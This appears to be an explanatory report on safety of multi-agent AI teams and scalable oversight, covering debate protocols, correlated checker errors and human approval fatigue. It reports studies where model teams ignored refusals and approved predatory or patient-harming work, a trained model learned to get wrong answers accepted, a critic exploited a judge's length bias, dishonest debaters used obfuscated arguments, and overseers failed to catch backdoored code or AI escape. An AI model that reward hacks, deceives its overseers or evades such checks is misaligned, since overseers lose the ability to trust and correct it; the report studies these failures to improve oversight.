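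The second mechanism affected members who did see the problem. Some emailed objections, which colleagues who hadn't considered the ethics often ignored. If a member refused to take part, the others stopped writing to it and carried on without it. The communications director then heard mainly from the willing members, so the final proposal seldom reflected a refusal. Other members responded to a bad idea by adding caveats. Shen and colleagues attribute this to helpfulness, since developers train models to accommodate requests, and in a team most requests come from other models.

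This weakens Drexler's argument that a single refusal can expose a deception. In the consultancy, a refusal exposed nothing because the member who refused could not stop the proposal or contact the client separately. A critic protects the client only if its objection reaches someone who has to address it.

The software teams failed in a more mundane way. In one run of the news task, a component wrote documentation stating that the program would minimise the spread of misinformation. Another component wrote the ranking rule:

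priority = 0.7 × misinformation score + 0.3 × confidence

The program then ranked articles by priority, so the stories most likely to be false appeared at the top. Of the 50 articles it recommended, 88% were misinformation, compared with 20% for a single model's program on the same task. The rule would make sense in a list for human moderators, who want to see the most suspicious articles first. Perhaps the component wrote the rule for such a list by mistake. If so, the team didn't sacrifice truth to attract readers, and the episode was more like the shop's missing login check than like the loan proposal.

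These software teams already had reviewers, because each worker needed another's approval before finishing. In one transcript, a worker with no instructions about misinformation devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had written a more balanced ranking method but approved the strategy without mentioning the difference. Reviewers generally ran the existing tests and didn't check whether the new work contradicted their own.

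The researchers generated 90 versions of the consultancy with between 3 and 16 members, some hierarchical, some flat and some connected at random. Rearranging the team made little difference, but the number of members instructed to ignore ethics mattered. Even with explicit permission to behave badly, single models in the sepsis task still refused to send dangerously ill patients home, while teams were more willing to.

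### Why adding reviewers was not enough

Shen and colleagues report that simple forms of review didn't close the gap. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up involving several of the same researchers, looked for something that would. It compared about a dozen ways of organising teams of one orchestrator and eight workers, run on five Claude models.

They worked mainly with new versions of the sepsis and news tasks. The sepsis task states two targets that no program can meet together. Of 100 test patients, 28 have sepsis. Treating a patient costs $4,000, and discharging one costs $500. The safety target is to catch at least 95% of the cases, which means treating at least 27 people. Even a program that never treated anyone unnecessarily would then spend an average of

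(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445

per patient, and the business target is $1,000. Keeping to the budget means treating 14 people at most, which is half the cases. Every component knows both targets, so the team has to decide which one to miss.

Review didn't reliably make the teams behave like a single model. The researchers tried giving each worker its own reviewer, having the workers review each other, and having the orchestrator review everyone. They repeated all three with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. They also tried telling every worker that it was personally responsible for the system's safety and, separately, telling workers to report any concern to the orchestrator. None of these changes eliminated the difference between the teams and a single model in the sepsis task. A group chat helped somewhat with the two most capable models.

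In the most reliable remedy, the orchestrator wrote a document setting out what safety required of the whole system before it divided up the work. It then made one worker the safety lead, responsible for the finished program and allowed to change any file in it. Together, these steps brought the sepsis scores back into the single-model range for all five models. In the news task, the scores came within a few points of the single model's for four models and fell 8 points short for the fifth. In a repeat of the consultancy tasks on Opus 4.1, an ethics lead with authority over the team was enough by itself to raise the ethics score above the single model's.

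Srinivasan and colleagues attribute the original failure to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on bystanders who each leave helping to someone else. Members of a team were less likely than a single model to run the complete program on real data, so they were less likely to discover that it would harm patients. When they did discover the harm, they were less likely to fix it. Some explained it away or treated it as another worker's problem.

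Across the models, a single model caught 24 percentage points more sepsis cases than a team. The difference fell to 4 points when the researchers adjusted for whether anyone had tested the whole program, noticed harm and tried to fix it, so these three behaviours statistically account for 84% of the gap. This estimate could be biased because the model that labelled the transcripts had access to each run's outcome. It had to support every label with a quotation, but information about patient deaths could still have influenced which evidence it selected. The explanation fits the news task less well, because the three behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap on only one model.

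The safety document barely changed how often anyone tested the program, but it improved the scores, apparently by making each worker more cautious about its own piece. The two measures may have worked best together because they worked in different ways.

Some support comes from outside Anthropic. Strange Loop Canon's *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations* describes an informal experiment in which each member of a team behaved reasonably within its role, yet the organisation, unlike a single model in the same scenario, ended up with a false picture of its own affairs. The essay's speculative explanation is that models tend not to go beyond the job descriptions in their instructions.

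A safety lead would have had a fair chance of catching the order leak at the online shop by logging in as one customer and trying to open another's orders. But this remedy conflicts with isolation, because a component that can change every file can also damage any of them. The shop would reduce the danger of neglect but depend more on one model.

### Facts lost at handoffs

The members of the sepsis team knew both targets and failed to act on the one that protected patients. A component can also fail because it never received the information it needed.

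In *Governance at the Boundary*, Li and Wang (2026) tested this with the checks a bank makes on customers to prevent money laundering. They wrote five scenarios and varied the details to get 100 cases. In each case, a model had to question the customer, look up records and decide what to do, following ten written rules. The rules required the model to escalate some cases, which meant freezing the account and passing the case to a person, and forbade it from escalating others.

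The researchers compared three designs. In the first, one model handled the whole case. In the second, a pipeline, one component spoke to the customer, another did the research and a third decided. Each saw only the summary from the one before. In the third, an orchestrator delegated work to specialised components and saw only their written reports.

Each case depended on one or more particular facts. The researchers counted how often a component discovered such a fact but it failed to reach the component that had to act on it. The table gives results for cases in which the fact had to cross two boundaries between components.

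| Design | Qwen2.5-32B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 0 of 16 (0%) | 0 of 27 (0%) |
| Pipeline | 9 of 16 (56%) | 1 of 30 (3%) |
| Orchestrator | 22 of 26 (85%) | 1 of 18 (6%) |

With Qwen, a fairly small open-weight model, the orchestrator design found 26 facts, compared with 16 for the single model, probably because delegating the work led to more specific questions. But only 4 of the 26 made it through the handoffs to the component making the decision, so it had fewer facts to work with than the single model did.

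The losses led to both missed escalations and unnecessary ones. In one scenario, a customer's company had an owner hidden behind a holding company, and the rules required a check on that person. Qwen's orchestrator design lost this fact in 8 of the 10 cases where it had found it, so nobody checked the owner and the case wasn't escalated. In another scenario, the customer had the same name as a politically exposed person (someone whose public position calls for extra scrutiny), but a different date of birth and nationality showed that they were different people. The design lost this mismatch in 14 of 16 cases, and the decision-maker escalated an innocent customer.

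Each failure happened because the component that wrote the summary treated the decisive fact as a detail. A report that mentions a possible match but omits the date of birth is accurate, but it leads to the wrong decision. Telling the decision-maker to be more careful wouldn't solve this, because it would escalate more innocent people as well as more guilty ones. Li and Wang suggest fixing in advance what a summary must contain. They also point out that the component that breaks a rule is often not the one that lost the fact, so an investigator who looks only at the bad decision will probably blame the wrong component.

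The counts are small, so they are better evidence for the mechanism than for any particular rate. With GPT-4.1-mini, each of the two divided designs lost one fact, which is too few to show that either is worse than a single model or that one is worse than the other. The single model's counts are zero by definition because it has no handoffs. The measurement relies on finding fixed markers in the text of each handoff, so it may count a fact as lost when a component has reworded it.

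A more serious limitation is that almost every attempt failed. Only 8 of 596 episodes ended with the task complete, no serious violation and the right decision about escalation. In each design, more than a third of the episodes were cut off before the end. The single model mishandled nearly every case even though it kept every fact in view, so it is a weak baseline for judging teams. Li and Wang acknowledge that they haven't shown the effect in the most capable models, in other kinds of work or with better instructions for writing handoffs.

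### Will better models close the gap?

There is some reason to hope so. Shen and colleagues repeated their experiments with Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released three months after Opus 4.1. To compare the two, they fitted an equation of this form to the scores:

score = constant + *β*₁ × team + *β*₂ × newer model + *β*₃ × (team × newer model)

"Team" is 1 for a team and 0 for a single model, and "newer model" is 1 for Opus 4.5 and 0 for Opus 4.1. The effect of working in a team is therefore *β*₁ for Opus 4.1 and *β*₁ + *β*₃ for Opus 4.5. For ethics in the consultancy, the effect was −0.483 for Opus 4.1 and −0.483 + 0.438 = −0.045 for Opus 4.5.

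| Task | Ethics gap, Opus 4.1 | Ethics gap, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News | 0.142 | No significant change |

The consultancy gap closed because the teams' ethics score rose by about 0.50, while the single model's rose by only 0.07. The researchers suspect that Anthropic had added safety training for this kind of work, because it had tested Opus 4.5 on tasks involving email. The teams' business advantage also fell, from 0.550 to 0.062, as one would expect if they had stopped writing predatory proposals. A few teams still produced proposals with very low ethics scores in the car-factory and election scenarios.

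In the news task, the newer model improved the single version and the team by about the same amount, 0.213. Both recommended less misinformation than before, but the team was still behind the single version by about as much.

OpenAI's models showed no consistent gap between teams and single models, but this doesn't show that the teams were safe. GPT-4.1 had low ethics scores with or without a team, which is unsurprising because OpenAI didn't train it on Anthropic's constitution. When a single model already scores badly, a team can't score far below it. Teams of GPT-5-mini often did worse than the single model even on business, and they had so much trouble sending emails in the right format that their ethics weren't really tested.

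The follow-up study casts doubt on steady improvement. In Srinivasan and colleagues' version of the sepsis task, the gap was about 5 percentage points for Opus 4.1 and 1 point for Sonnet 4.6, but 35 points for Opus 4.6, 36 for Opus 4.7 and 59 for Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five. In the news task, however, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four had gaps of 12 to 17 points.

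A gap of 59 points means that the Mythos Preview teams' programs caught at most 41% of sepsis cases. The budget allowed for treating half of them, so the teams may well have kept to the budget at the expense of the patients' target. It is unclear why the strongest model would do this, but more capable models may follow their assignments more precisely. Srinivasan and colleagues note that staying within an assigned task is often sensible, because a worker that freely changes other people's work can cause harm of its own. But if every worker does so in a team without a safety lead, none of them looks after the patients.

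If that is right, a stronger model will probably write better summaries and lose fewer facts, as GPT-4.1-mini did compared with Qwen. But it won't necessarily take on a responsibility that nobody has given it.

The single model may be a poor standard of good behaviour. In the original sepsis task, single models running on Opus 4.5 mostly wrote programs that treated every patient. Such programs get a perfect safety score, but they make no medical decisions, and no hospital could afford them. Some of the teams found ways to treat patients selectively while still catching nearly all the cases, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge that a real hospital might prefer that. A modest gap in safety scores can therefore mean that the team did the job and the single model avoided it, though this doesn't excuse programs that miss more than half the cases.

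On the present evidence, teams of models need their own tests. Better models have closed the gap on some tasks, but nobody could have predicted which ones from the single models' scores, or the news results from the sepsis results. All the clear gaps in these team comparisons come from one company's models, so we don't know how far they extend to other companies' models. The online shop therefore has reason to test the whole system again when it switches to a newer model that scores better when tested alone, using tasks in which a customer's interests conflict with the instructions to the workers.

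## What does an overseer miss when the work is beyond it?

In the team experiments, reviewers and workers ran on the same model, so a reviewer that approved bad work could in principle have understood what was wrong with it. But many overseers are less capable than the systems they check. A company may have its newest model write code and a cheaper one review it, and the person who approves the release may know less about the code than either model. Research on scalable oversight looks for ways for a weaker overseer to supervise a stronger system.

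A more capable model makes fewer mistakes, but they are harder to spot. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), 15 models checked answers written by 15 models of varying strength. Weak models often contradicted themselves, which gave the checkers a reason to reject their wrong answers. When strong models made an early mistake, such as missing a case, they tended to reason consistently from it, and the checkers accepted more of their wrong answers.

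Better work can therefore leave the residual risk unchanged. In the online shop example, one change in 1,000 got past the reviewer with a security gap. Suppose the shop switches to a better coding model, and the share of changes with a gap falls from one in 100 to one in 200. If the reviewer now catches eight in ten gaps instead of nine, one change in 1,000 still gets past the reviewer with a gap.

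### Checking one step at a time

An overseer that can't judge a whole piece of work may still be able to judge a small part of it. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a very favourable case. A model that gets each step right 999,999 times in a million has a 37% chance of finishing a million steps without an error. The researchers split the task into single steps, corrected errors as they went, and discarded outputs whose form suggested something had gone wrong. Their system finished the task without a mistake.

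Each of those steps had one correct action, and the task needed only the right sequence of actions. In most work, someone also has to fit the pieces together. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) traced wrong answers about value-added tax to the first step that failed. With the least splitting, 49 runs went wrong, and 30 of those failed first at deciding which country's rules applied. Moderate splitting removed most or all of the failures at that step and cut the total to 34. The finest splitting raised it back to 46, and 39 of those failed first at the last step, where a worker with a very narrow role had to reconcile all the earlier results.

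An overseer who approves pieces one at a time can miss the same kind of error. In an example from *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026), an assistant reviews a company's software subscriptions to save money. It closes the budget gap by cancelling a cheap tool that hardly anyone uses, but a tool the company is keeping depends on the cancelled one. The cancellation looks sensible to anyone who checks it against the budget.

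Some questions also stay difficult however finely a builder divides them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that splitting a question of judgment often produces smaller questions of judgment, on which experts may still disagree. Splitting helps if the smaller questions are easier than the original, but someone then has to combine the answers, which is hard when a reason to doubt one answer is also a reason to doubt others.

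### Debate before a weaker judge

Even when an overseer can check any single step, there may be far too many to check them all. To get around this, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 that two equally capable models argue for opposite answers while a weaker judge, either a person or a model, decides who wins. Each debater gains by exposing the other's mistakes, so the judge only has to settle the points they end up disputing.

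At the shop, the model that wrote the download button might claim that customers can download only their own orders. Its opponent objects that anyone who changes the customer number in the page's address can download a stranger's orders. The first model replies that the shop's login software blocks such requests, and the opponent answers that the shop runs an old version without that feature. The judge can then settle the dispute by looking up the version number. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example.

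Irving and his colleagues proved that a judge with time for only a fairly short check can use a debate to get correct answers to problems that would take vastly longer to solve directly. Similarly, nobody can check every continuation of a chess position to confirm that it is winning, but a spectator can see who wins when two perfect players finish the game. The proof assumes that both debaters play perfectly, which would require unlimited computing power.

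### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Real debaters have limited computing power, and this mattered in practice. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on tests in which people debated physics questions before human judges. They found and fixed several ways to cheat. For example, they stopped debaters from evading questions by making each side state definite claims, one of which became the subject of the next round. But they had no fix for one problem, which they called obfuscated arguments.

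A dishonest debater can build a long argument for a false conclusion out of many plausible claims, without knowing which are false. Each claim would probably be true if the conclusion were true, and has about an even chance of being true if the conclusion is false. After enough of these claims, the debater has probably assumed something false that is strong enough to support the conclusion. The opponent knows the conclusion is wrong but can't find the false claim either.

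For example, computers can quickly establish that a number with hundreds of digits is not prime, meaning that it is a product of smaller numbers, yet they may be unable to find those smaller numbers. A dishonest debater who says that the number is prime can split the possible divisors into ranges and claim that each range contains none. The opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can't say which without finding a divisor.

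An honest argument and a dishonest one can look much the same to the judge. In both cases, one debater presents a long argument and the other says it must contain a mistake somewhere. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument is correct, and so is almost every step in the dishonest one. If just one of 1,000 steps is false, a judge who checks 100 at random has a one in ten chance of finding it.

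The judge can't reject arguments just for being long, because a correct explanation for a layperson may also be long. Experts often know the answer from experience and have to work out a step-by-step justification afterwards. When Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of some honest arguments, they found that the judge would often need to be at least 99% sure about a single step to side with the honest debater. They concluded that debate can establish only two kinds of argument: those small enough for the debaters to search for a flaw, and those robust enough that a false conclusion would require many flaws.

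### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a debate in which the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw. In this debate, a prover defends an answer, and an estimator estimates how likely each part of the argument is to be true.

1. The prover splits its answer into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives probabilities for those claims.
3. The prover chooses a claim whose probability it thinks is wrong, and says whether the figure is too high or too low.
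4. They repeat this with the chosen claim until they reach one that a person can judge.

The prover gains if it gets the direction of the error right and loses if it gets it wrong, in proportion to the size of the error. Suppose an argument rests on ten claims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 when the claim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. On average, it gains

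0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

The prover also gains nothing on average by saying "too high". The estimator can therefore reject the conclusion without locating the flaw in the argument, and a prover that also hasn't located it has nothing to gain by challenging the estimator.

The guarantee has two parts. In the formulas, *d* is the number of levels of splitting, and *ρ* (rho) measures how easily errors in the evidence can overturn the conclusion.

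- A prover that tells the truth, can answer all its own smaller claims and has a robust argument earns an expected payoff of at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1), whatever the estimator does.
- For any prover, there is an estimator that limits its average payoff to at most (share of questions answered correctly)/*ρ*^(*d*+1) + *η*. The allowance *η* (eta) gets smaller as the estimator does more computing.

A prover that answers 70% of questions correctly therefore has an expected payoff of at most slightly more than 70% of what an honest prover is guaranteed. The estimator needs somewhat more computing power than the prover, but not the unlimited amount that the 2018 proof assumed.

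Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that the honest prover can find a stable argument, meaning one with a low *ρ*. In such an argument, if each piece of evidence has at most a probability *ε* (epsilon) of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes must be at most *ρ* × *ε*.

Suppose that 66 of 99 studies support a drug and that the majority decides. At least 17 of the 66, about a quarter, would have to be wrong to change the result, so *ρ* is about 4. If only 50 of the 99 support the drug, one error is enough to change the result. If that error is equally likely to fall on any of the 50, it affects each study one time in 50 but changes the result every time, so *ρ* is 50.

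An honest prover with only a fragile argument loses, even when both debaters know that its answer is right. This is safe but not always useful. Mathematical proofs are fragile in this sense, and security claims often are too, although computers can check many proofs directly. If there are 50 ways to reach the shop's order records, the claim that customers see only their own orders depends on all 50 having a login check. Putting one gateway in front of the records would make the claim much easier to defend.

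The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so the judge may get an individual question wrong. The estimator's work grows very steeply with the number of claims at each level. The bound contains a factor of 2^(3*q*) for *q* claims, which is about a billion for ten. Three researchers found an error in the main theorem of an earlier version of the paper, corrected the definition of stability and joined as authors of the July 2026 version.

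*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler successor by the same three researchers and a fourth. The opponent can either show that the argument is too fragile, in which case the prover loses at once, or choose a claim to examine without knowing which claim is false. If the prover says that 66 of 99 studies support the drug when fewer than half do, at least 17 of those 66 claims are false, so a random choice finds a false one about a quarter of the time. With three levels of splitting, the opponent catches the lie about once in 64 debates, and 300 debates would catch it with a probability of roughly 99%. The full argument would contain 99³, or nearly a million, of the smallest claims.

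This version works on each individual question, and honesty is the best strategy for each side, whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that relies only on people's answers to questions can do substantially better. Debate therefore can't handle fragile arguments unless researchers can assume more about how people's judgments relate to each other.

### How real judges respond

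These proofs assume that the judge will answer the final small question correctly. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested human judges on little-known developments in science and technology. The judges chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Other participants questioned a single model that argued for an assigned answer, right or wrong, and their accuracy hardly changed (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

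Debate helped, but the judges were still wrong more than 40% of the time on a question with two possible answers. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

Most people who use AI at work don't have a debate to judge. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that someone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the single-adviser position. The person at the shop who reads only the reviewer's report is in the same position.

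Judges also respond to things other than the evidence. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read debates between two models about who was guilty in detective stories, then decide for themselves. Changing one side's rhetorical style moved verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether or not that side was accusing the real culprit. The researchers used only debates in which the change had already swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary differences in style may have less effect.

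A model that learns from a judge's verdicts will tend to find such weaknesses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. Without a critic, the model learned to get wrong answers accepted, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. When a critic argued against each answer, the judge remained reliable for much longer. The best accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% for a model that learned from the true answers.

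The critic also exploited the judge. In early trials, its criticisms grew longer and it won almost every time, because the judge favoured long texts. The researchers had to limit criticisms to 150 words, and they think trained debaters will probably learn to manipulate the judge unless developers restrict them. A word limit also stops an honest critic from explaining a complicated fault.

### Oversight and the ability gap

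Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how an overseer's chances change with the difference in ability. They used Elo ratings, a system from chess that converts a difference in rating into a probability of winning:

overseer's chance = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating)/400))

A player rated 400 points below its opponent wins about one game in 11. The researchers measured general ability with Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which people vote for the better of two models' answers. They had models play four different games against each other and gave each model separate ratings as overseer and as opponent. For each game, they fitted lines relating these ratings to general ability. The table shows the estimated success rates for an overseer whose general rating is 400 points below its opponent's.

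| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | As a group of five villagers, find the one hidden killer by discussion and voting | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose the correct answer after hearing both sides | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

At this gap, the debate judge barely does better than chance. Its result looks much better than the others because a judge who guesses is right half the time. More encouragingly, judges improved as their general ability rose, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. In Backdoor Code, extra ability helped the attacker more than the overseer. Stronger attackers more often wrote backdoors that worked, though they didn't hide them any better.

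These percentages already include the benefit of chaining overseers. In a chain, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Smaller gaps make each check easier, but every check has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose the first overseer is 500 points below the final system, the task gives overseers a 200-point advantage at equal ability, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill at the task. The formula of Engels and colleagues then gives these results:

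| Steps in the chain | Overseer's chance at each step | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 43% | 18% |
| 3 | 55% | 16% |

Adding a second step to the chain of oversight helps slightly, but adding a third lowers the chance of success. Chains help much more when the task strongly favours the overseer, and in some versions of the model they raise the chance of success from about 5% to about 95%. If the task would favour an opponent as able as the overseer, a single check is best.

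The estimates come from fitted lines and from older models, such as GPT-4o, that researchers told to deceive. Apparently nobody has repeated the four games with 2026 models, but newer experiments suggest that the gap in general ability is too crude a measure.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports the effect of adding a critic to five pairings of a strong model with a weaker judge, on programming and logic problems. The critic helped in three pairings, where it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise its objections without checking them. Five pairings are too few to show which condition matters more. Later rounds of argument had no measurable effect, so one independent criticism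 may give most of the benefit.

An overseer's effort also matters. In *ReplayRCA* (2026), models supervised other models as they worked and could step in before a failure. The two best supervisors, Gemini 3.8 Flash and the small open-weight model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, wrote about 5,900 and 8,700 tokens of reasoning at each checkpoint. GPT-6.1 Sol, which did less well, wrote about 1,000. Some of the differences between supervisors could be due to chance, but anyone choosing a reviewer should find out how thoroughly it checks, as well as how capable it is.

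### People who approve AI work in volume

A well-designed debate should take very little of a person's time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) calculates that a judge may need to inspect only a few well-chosen points in the transcript, even for complex questions. But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading AI company using such methods in production. In ordinary products, people are mostly asked to approve one request after another.

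Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* quotes Anthropic's figure that users of Claude Code accept 93% of permission requests. Anthropic describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention. The figure alone doesn't establish that, since accepting 93% of requests would be reasonable if at least 93% were harmless. To find out how carefully people check, researchers have to follow the same people over time or give them requests they ought to refuse.

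*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written changes to public software projects in 2025. Over 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% in the reviewers' earliest tenth of reviews to 42.4% in their latest tenth. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%. Approval of changes written by people fell over the same period in the same projects, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient about everything.

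This suggests growing deference, but the AI-written code may also have improved. All four of the main coding agents were updated that year, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of the code's quality. The drop in comments is weaker evidence of deference than it seems, because reviewers who approve a change have fewer objections to write down. Reviewers' median response time also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. That could mean they read more carefully, though the researchers think it more likely that changes waited in a longer queue.

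Even a modest loss of attention would matter to the shop. After months of uneventful approvals, the person who signs off releases might catch a quarter of the remaining security gaps instead of half. The share of changes that go live with a gap would then rise from one in 2,000 to about one in 1,300, and the approval records would not show that anything had changed.

Hiring more reviewers helps only up to a point. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models an economy in which AI work can grow without limit but the supply of qualified human checkers cannot, so the share of work that people can verify shrinks towards zero. If companies fill the gap with AI checkers, the share of work that has passed a check may look steady. But if the checkers tend to make the same mistakes as the models they check, the share of work that is sound can still fall.

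## How often do separate checks fail together?

Builders stack safeguards because the chance that all of them fail at once can be tiny. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail together is (1/10)¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If the safeguards always fail on the same occasions, as critics with a shared blind spot might, the probability is one in ten.

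Each safeguard works equally well in both scenarios, so testing them one at a time can't show which figure is closer to the truth. Finding out requires testing them on the same cases and counting how often they fail together.

### A formula for two checkers

Suppose two checkers judge the same set of false claims. The first accepts a share *p*₁ of them, and the second a share *p*₂. False agreement happens when both accept the same false claim. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show that the rate of false agreement depends only on *p*₁, *p*₂ and the correlation between the checkers' errors.

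Let *E*₁ be 1 when the first checker is wrong about a claim and 0 when it is right, and define *E*₂ in the same way for the second. The product *E*₁*E*₂ is 1 only when both are wrong, so its average is the rate of false agreement. The covariance of *E*₁ and *E*₂ is the average of their product minus the product of their averages:

covariance = false agreement − *p*₁*p*₂

The correlation *ρ* is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations. For a quantity that is 1 with probability *p* and otherwise 0, the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)). Rearranging gives

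false agreement = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))√(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The first term is the overlap that would occur by coincidence. The second is the extra overlap that comes from making the same mistakes. For error rates of 10% and 5% and a correlation of 0.3, the result is

0.1 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.218 ≈ 0.025

| Correlation | False claims that both accept | Share of the better checker's misses that the other catches |
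|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 51% |
| 0.69 (the highest possible here) | 5% | 0% |

False agreement can't exceed 5% because the better checker is wrong only 5% of the time. Even a correlation of 0.3 between the checkers' errors makes false agreement about five times as common as it would be if the errors were unrelated.

Correlated errors reduce the value of a weak second check even more. The online shop's reviewer misses one security gap in ten, and the person who signs off releases catches half of all gaps. If their errors were unrelated, 5% of gaps would get past both. With a correlation of 0.3, 9.5% do, so the person catches only about one in 20 of the gaps that the reviewer missed. If one change in 100 contains a gap, about one change in 1,050 goes live with a gap, compared with one in 1,000 if the shop had no human check.

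The formula also shows that a checker with less correlated errors isn't always better. If the builder in the first example replaces the 5% checker with one that is wrong 10% of the time but whose errors correlate at only 0.2 with the other's, false agreement rises from 2.5% to 2.8%.

### Programs from separate authors

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification without consulting each other. A computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. The Airbus A310 used two such programs to control the slats and flaps on its wings. If the programs disagreed, the system disconnected and backup procedures took over.

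The safety case for multi-version programming assumed that programs written by different people would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and told them not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

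Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on about 126 tests. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared faults came from gaps in the students' knowledge of geometry. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle they form at one of the points. They are in line if the angle is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. Such faults appeared at both universities. The student with the most experience of similar software also made several of the same mistakes as others. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others and lead different people to make the same mistakes.

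The result was controversial. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson complained that some supporters of N-version programming had made inaccurate statements about their work. They had studied a single application and concluded only that the method may be less reliable than it would be if versions failed independently, not that it never works.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of the students. They used the same specification and accepted 48 programs from five agent systems, written in three programming languages. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Of the 158 pairs of faulty programs from different agent systems, 87 failed on exactly the same tests. Many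 of the faulty programs made the same geometric mistake. They should have calculated the smallest circle that contains three points, but they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger.

Voting still helped. When Ron and colleagues tested every possible group of three programs, a majority vote failed 131 times on average, compared with 387 times for a single program. However, one very bad program caused more than half of the single-program failures, and two better programs can easily outvote it. The other 47 programs failed about 173 times on average, so voting improved on a typical program much less than it improved on the overall average. The least reliable groups still failed 419 times, because a vote can't correct a mistake that most of the programs in the group share.

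In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the expected benefit remains in practice. They had 12 models solve 224 programming problems. A majority vote among five programs raised the share of problems solved without error from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have brought. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Rewording the instructions made almost no difference. These results matter for the online shop if its workers and reviewer are one model with different instructions.

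### Models that make the same mistakes

As models improve, they make fewer mistakes, but the mistakes that remain are more alike. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) compared 130 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. They measured how much each pair's answers overlapped beyond what the models' accuracy alone would produce. They then sorted the models into five groups by accuracy, compared each model with those from other developers in its group, and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

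One possible explanation for the trend is that good models get only the hardest questions wrong, and those questions confuse everyone. Goel and colleagues checked this and found that similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. They haven't established what causes the trend.

In the same study, nine models also marked other models' written answers without seeing the correct ones. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One judge, a large Qwen model from Alibaba, marked a small Qwen model correct 71% of the time and a large Llama model from Meta 67% of the time. On the multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

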